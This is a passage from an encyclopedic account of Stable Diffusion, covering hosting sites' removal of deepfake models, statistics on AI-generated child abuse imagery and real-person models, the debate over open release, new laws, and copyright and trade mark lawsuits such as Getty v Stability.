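Hosting sites can also remove fine-tuned variants, but their success depends on which rules they try to enforce. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* lists Civitai and Stability among the companies that made child-safety commitments in April 2024. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of minors. Its rules on adults were weaker, restricting the sample images on a model's page but not clearly prohibiting models of real people who had not consented. Hugging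 Face prohibited such models but still hosted almost 200 of them.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. The site cited new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then organised to save the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder for casual visitors to find.

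### How much misuse there is, and how much involves Stable Diffusion

Of the two main sources of numbers, the IWF counts criminal images that its analysts have seen, while Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted models that people could download to make pictures of real individuals.

For its 2023 study, the Internet Watch Foundation collected all 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Twelve analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal. They judged 2,562 to be realistic enough to fall under the law on indecent photographs of children, and another 416 to be criminal under the law on drawings and other non-photographic images. *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), the charity's follow-up report, found 3,512 criminal images on the same forum. Because offenders gather there, both counts show what such people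 were making but are little guide to how common the images are elsewhere. In 2023, AI-generated content of any kind, legal or not, featured in 0.06% of all reports to the charity.

The charity's later totals cover everything it found. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover a page with a single image or hundreds. Videos increased from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes all of these videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Stable Diffusion makes still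 images, so other models probably account for much of the recent growth.

Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves to the IWF and the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, 420 of these reports were about images the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have involved ordinary editing software.

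None of these counts is broken down by model. The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in 2023 that offenders overwhelmingly favoured one open-source tool, which it chose not to name. The tool was very likely Stable Diffusion, which the same report calls the leading open-source image model and which had few rivals at the time. The 2026 report finds that offenders still prefer open-source models, but by then there were many more to choose from.

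The Oxford study does separate the models, though not in its first count. Hawkins and colleagues first collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 image models of all kinds, with 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A few uploaders were very active, including one account that had posted 975 of the models.

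For a second sample, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, left out the little-used ones, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | Stable Diffusion variants | Flux variants |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sample | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those models on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

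About 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Flux, the rival model from Black Forest Labs, had been out for only five months, but its deepfake variants had almost as many downloads as Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion created the demand for such models and the habit of sharing them, but by the end of 2024 it was no longer the main choice for new ones. The sample's results can't be extended to the 34,439, because the sample excludes models named only after their subjects.

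For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures and instead inferred the models' purpose from their names, tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid such tags, so the tags probably understate how many models people used for pornography. Download counts also don't show how many pictures people made, since a single download may have led to none or to thousands.

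### The argument over open release

Mostaque argued in 2022 that a few unelected companies should not control a powerful technology, and that people were responsible for what they did with it. He expected only a very small share of uses to be harmful. In a statement for a House of Representatives hearing, Stability AI (2023) added that open release lets developers adapt a model and build new applications on it. Open release also helped researchers, as the studies of stereotypes and memorisation show.

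On 20 September 2022, within a month of the launch, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the White House's national security adviser and its science office. She supported wider access to AI but called this release unsafe. People had already used the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and pictures of violently beaten Asian women. She urged the officials to consider export controls on such models.

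*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, image editors or a web search. Its framework also considers how well existing defences work and how easily they could adapt. For many feared uses, such as cyberattacks, the paper found too little evidence that open models made things worse. The case was stronger for sexual images of real people. Before 2022 people could make these in Photoshop, but each picture took skill and time, whereas a fine-tuned model can produce them in any number. The IWF's evidence suggests that open models also add to the risk of child abuse imagery, since offenders avoid hosted services and choose models they can run unobserved.

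The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them yet, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The report formally concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, more than any version of Stable Diffusion has.

Critics of open release reply that waiting for evidence makes sense for decisions that can be reversed. A company can withdraw a hosted model when the harm becomes clear, but published weights stay in circulation, as version 1.5 did. This is a strong argument for caution before releasing a new model, but a much weaker one for restricting Stable Diffusion now, because a ban on further distribution would mostly affect people who obey it.

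### Laws on uses and tools

Lawmakers have instead targeted the harmful images and the tools made to produce them. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. South Korea went further after a wave of deepfakes in schools in 2024, criminalising the possession or viewing of sexually explicit deepfakes.

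An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Regulators can use it against companies that offer such products, but they have no company to fine when someone runs a model on a private computer.

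In 2023 it was already illegal in the UK to make or possess realistic AI images of child abuse, but not to possess a model fine-tuned to produce them. The government's Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating such images. Possessing such a model would be an offence even if police found no images made with it. In March 2026 the bill was in its late stages in the House of Lords, and the Internet Watch Foundation expected it to become law within weeks.

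## Lawsuits over training images, model weights and watermarks

A dispute over Stable Diffusion can concern three separate acts: copying pictures to train the model, distributing the finished weights, and producing a new picture with them. Different people may do each of these in different countries, and each country has its own copyright law. If a company copies a photograph onto a server in the United States, UK copyright law generally doesn't cover the copying, even if people in Britain later use the resulting model.

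Watermarks also raise a question under trade mark law, because a generated picture with a garbled "Getty Images" logo across it may mislead people about where it came from, even if it copies nobody's photograph.

### Getty Images in London

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. Stability admitted that the English part of LAION-5B listed about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites, roughly one entry in 190. Getty's London claim originally covered all three acts, but Getty dropped most of it shortly before closing submissions in June 2025.

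Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. It dropped the claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. It also dropped a claim over its rights in its picture database, which depended on the other two. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether training a model on copyrighted pictures in the UK would be lawful.

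What remained of the copyright case was secondary infringement, which in UK law means liability for importing or dealing in an infringing copy, as opposed to making one. Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 cover anyone who imports or commercially distributes "an article" which they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty's argument ran as follows:

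1. The model weights are an article, although they are not a physical object.
2. Making the weights involved copying Getty's pictures, which would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK.
3. An article made in this way is an infringing copy, whether or not it contains a copy of anything.
4. People imported the weights by downloading them in the UK, and Stability distributed them commercially.
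5. Stability had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy.

The judge rejected Stability's argument that an article has to be tangible. The 1988 Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and courts normally read a statute in light of later technology. Parliament had not foreseen cloud storage, but the judge saw an electronic copy in the cloud as the same kind of thing as one on a floppy disk. The judge also reasoned that if only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever someone traded in copies purely online.

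The judge also accepted that downloading the weights amounts to importing them, and found that versions 2 and SDXL had been downloaded many times in the UK, perhaps millions. The High Court of Justice had internal messages as evidence of what Stability knew. In June 2022, before the first release, Mostaque and colleagues discussed removing watermarks from the training data, and one of them predicted "a ton of noise" whether or not the training turned out to be legal. If Getty had been right about the meaning of "infringing copy", this evidence would have been enough.

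But Smith held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips that let PlayStation 2 consoles run copied games. The judge there held that a console's memory chip was an infringing copy during the fraction of a second it held the game data. Getty stressed his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not remain a copy afterwards. Smith answered that the memory chip had briefly held a copy, whereas the weights never had. Training exposed the weights to copies stored elsewhere and changed their values, but the resulting weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned during training.

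Getty also argued that the purpose of the law supported its reading, since otherwise a company could copy works abroad without permission and import the benefits. Smith replied that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because the parties disagreed about whether the model was an infringing copy. Her textual argument is stronger. The Act uses "copy" throughout to mean a reproduction of a work, and it would be odd for the word to lose that meaning in "infringing copy". But her ruling does leave the gap Getty described. After the judgment, a lawyer wrote in a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons that developers whose models store no training data can avoid UK copyright by doing the copying elsewhere.

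The judgment depended heavily on Getty's concession that the weights contained no copies of its works. Getty also had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of them. However, researchers had extracted about a hundred other training images from version 1.4. The owner of one of those images could still argue that the weights contain a copy, because the judgment does not rule that out. Such a claim would cover only a few images, while Getty wanted a ruling that covered millions.

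Getty accepted that using DreamStudio imports nothing into the UK, because the model stays on servers abroad and the user receives only a picture. Even if Getty's reading of the Act were correct, therefore, this kind of liability would apply only to companies that let people download their weights, and not to closed services run from abroad.

### The watermark findings

Getty won part of its trademark claim. Stable Diffusion had been trained on so many photographs with Getty's watermarks that it sometimes reproduced them in the images it generated. Under section 10(1) of the UK's Trade Marks Act 1994, using an identical mark for identical goods or services is an infringement without proof of confusion. If the mark is only similar, section 10(2) requires a likelihood of confusion. These tests were awkward to apply because every generated watermark is distorted differently, and the judge ruled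 on particular images.

| Version | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark (Getty's cheaper brand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.4, through DreamStudio or the API | No infringement found | Infringement under both sections, based on two example pictures |
| 1.1–1.4, downloaded from CompVis's pages | Stability not liable for the release | Stability not liable for the release |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Infringement under section 10(2), based on one picture of a Japanese temple garden | None produced in Getty's experiments |
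| SDXL and 1.6 | No evidence of any UK user generating one | No evidence of any UK user generating one |

The judge thought the absence of iStock marks from version 2's output suggested that Stability had at least partly succeeded in filtering watermarked pictures out of the training data.

Getty also claimed that the watermarks damaged its reputation. Prompts such as "Obama, news photo" produced ugly, distorted pictures with Getty's name on them, and the judge accepted that the worry was reasonable. But Getty could not show how often people in the UK typed such prompts, or that anyone had bought fewer photographs as a result. The judge also rejected the claim that Stability had exploited Getty's good name, because most users would throw away a picture with a watermark. She called her trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and refused to award additional damages.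 By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions concerned.

### The appeal, and two German rulings

On 16 December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), she explained that no court had considered the question before and that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings because she thought it had no real prospect of overturning them.

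The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and does not appear to have given judgment yet. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if no actual copy was made, according to Tobitt's (2025) summary in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*. Stability argued the opposite at trial and called Getty's reading "exorbitant" on the grounds that training had not stored or reproduced the pictures in the weights. If Getty wins, the judge's other findings would count heavily against Stability, because she has already decided that downloads are imports and that the company had the knowledge required for liability. If Getty loses, its abandoned claims over training and outputs will still be undecided.

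A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result on different facts. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the text in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models had memorised it. It held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies, even though the weights store them only as numbers. The two judgments conflict less than some commentators have suggested, because GEMA proved memorisation, whereas Getty had conceded that there was none in its case.

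German courts have also considered the list of training images. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check it against its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under an exception for scientific research, and a higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025. The agency's terms forbade automated downloading, but the higher court held that the ban was not in a form machines could read at the time. Neither ruling covers the later training of Stable Diffusion, for which its developers had to store the pictures and go through them repeatedly, whereas LAION needed each one only for a brief check.

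### Getty Images in California

Getty's American case does concern the training itself. Getty sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023, then withdrew that case on 14 August 2025 and filed a new one the same day in northern California, where Stability accepted that the court had jurisdiction. US copyright claims expire after three years, and Getty filed the new case eight days before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release.

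Stability asked the court to dismiss six of Getty's seven claims. Judge Trina Thompson dismissed one in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 23 April. In that claim, Getty alleged that the watermarks were false copyright information, which US law prohibits only if the defendant knows it is false and intends it to help or hide infringement. Thompson thought the complaint showed knowledge but not intent, since Getty described the watermarks as accidental by-products of training. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend the claim.

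The trade mark claims went forward. Stability had invoked *Dastar* (2003), in which the Supreme Court stopped companies from using trade mark law to demand credit for copied content. Thompson found that Getty's complaint was different because it concerned Getty's name on pictures that Getty had not made. She also accepted, for now, that Getty might be a household name, which is required for a claim that the watermarks dilute its brand. The similar claim about reputation failed in London, where Getty had to produce evidence, whereas the California judge was only deciding whether the facts Getty alleged, if true, could support a claim.

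Stability had not asked the judge to dismiss Getty's copyright claim, so the claim's survival is not evidence of its strength. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) wrongly reported that she had also found the claim sufficient. The case centres on this claim, which covers more than 12 million photographs.

The timetable required the two sides to finish gathering evidence by 18 September 2026 and to attempt mediation within about a month. They had chosen Louis Meisinger, a retired judge, as mediator, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows these cases. Its *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) lists a hearing on 13 July 2027 for motions that could decide the case without a trial. If the case continues, the court's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) schedules a 14-day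 jury trial starting on 18 January 2028. Getty has said it will use findings of fact from the London case, which could help it show what Stability knew.

### The artists' class action

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, had sued first, filing a complaint against Stability, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt on 13 January 2023. They asked to represent all artists whose work was used in training. They called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" that stored compressed copies of the training images and recombined them, which would make every picture it produced infringing.

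In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed almost all of these claims. He let Andersen continue against Stability over the copying of her work for training, but dismissed the other two artists' copyright claims because they had not registered their copyrights. He doubted that every output could infringe when the artists did not allege that outputs resembled their works, and he told them to explain what they meant by compressed copies. According to Akin Gump's *Amended Complaints Filed in Copyright Cases* (2023), the new complaint of 29 November identified particular works and alleged similarity more specifically. It also added Runway as a defendant and more artists as plaintiffs, including Grzegorz Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name users often typed into prompts to imitate his style.

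On 12 August 2024 Orrick allowed the direct and contributory copyright infringement claims in the artists' amended complaint to proceed, along with trade mark claims, according to Manatt's *Artists' Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles* (2024). He dismissed the claims over removed copyright information for good. The ruling matters for open weights because it addressed the theory that the model itself contains copies. The artists cited research on extracting training images, and a boast by Mostaque that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Orrick held that works might be present in the model as mathematical representations and still count as copies. If so, anyone who distributes the weights could be distributing the artists' works.

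Mostaque's boast cannot be literally true, because the weights have room for only a tiny fraction of the training set, but a judge at that stage has to accept plausible allegations as true. The artists will eventually have to prove that the model holds copies of their own works, which Getty conceded in London that it could not do. Extraction has mostly succeeded with pictures that were duplicated many times, so a famous image is more likely to be recovered than an ordinary page from an artist's portfolio.

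On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The hearing had already been moved from November 2026 to February 2027. The judge wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays. There is no trial date. Copyright claims continue against all four companies, and trade mark claims continue only against Midjourney.

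Class certification could matter as much as the merits, because it decides whether the artists may sue on behalf of others or only for themselves. Ownership of a picture can be hard to prove. In London, Getty lost its claim over two photographs of storm clouds above a cricket ground because it could not show which of its companies had employed the photographer. Smith declined to say how many of Getty's works Stability had used, partly because checking the ownership of each one would be impractical. Lawyers for a class of artists can expect the same objection.

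### Fair use and the EVOX case

No US court has decided whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Photographs and paintings are creative works, and training usually copies them whole, so the argument is mainly about purpose and market effect.

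Stability is trying to win on this defence early in a newer case. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that on 12 October Stability argued that training a general-purpose image model was fair use as a matter of law. Stability also argued that EVOX had sued too late, because both the model and the LAION lists were public by October 2022. It said that EVOX's claim over the model's outputs was an attempt to own a look (white backgrounds, camera height, lighting), and that users make the pictures. Runway and DeviantArt say they did not train the model. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

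Asking for a fair use ruling at this point is ambitious, since establishing the effect on a market usually takes evidence. The time limit argument may be more dangerous to EVOX. If the court accepts it, most owners who have not yet sued over the training of version 1 would be too late. Getty, the artists and claims over more recently trained versions would be largely unaffected.

Stability also relies on *Doe v. GitHub*, a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind judges in California. Stability argues that, under this ruling, generating a new picture without EVOX's watermark does not count as removing the watermark. That reading would rule out one kind of claim over outputs, but it would not obviously help against Getty, which complains that the model adds watermarks.

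In the most important recent decision on fair use, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled on 29 September 2026 for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a system meant to compete with Westlaw. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges held that copyright protected 2,243 of these summaries and that Ross's use of them was not fair. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training.

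Getty can draw on this because it alleges that customers generate pictures with Stable Diffusion instead of licensing photographs. But the court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and Stability can say that its model makes new pictures for countless purposes. The ruling also does not bind judges in California, where Getty moved its case before the ruling was issued. It would have been a favourable and binding precedent in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit.

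Californian judges have been more receptive to the fair use defence. In June 2025 two of them, in the same federal district as Getty's and the artists' cases, held that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the Meta case, said the writers who sued had lost because they offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that competition from large numbers of machine-made works could defeat the defence in many other cases. Stock photographs may test that idea better than novels, since customers who need a generic picture, such as one of a handshake, may not care who took it.
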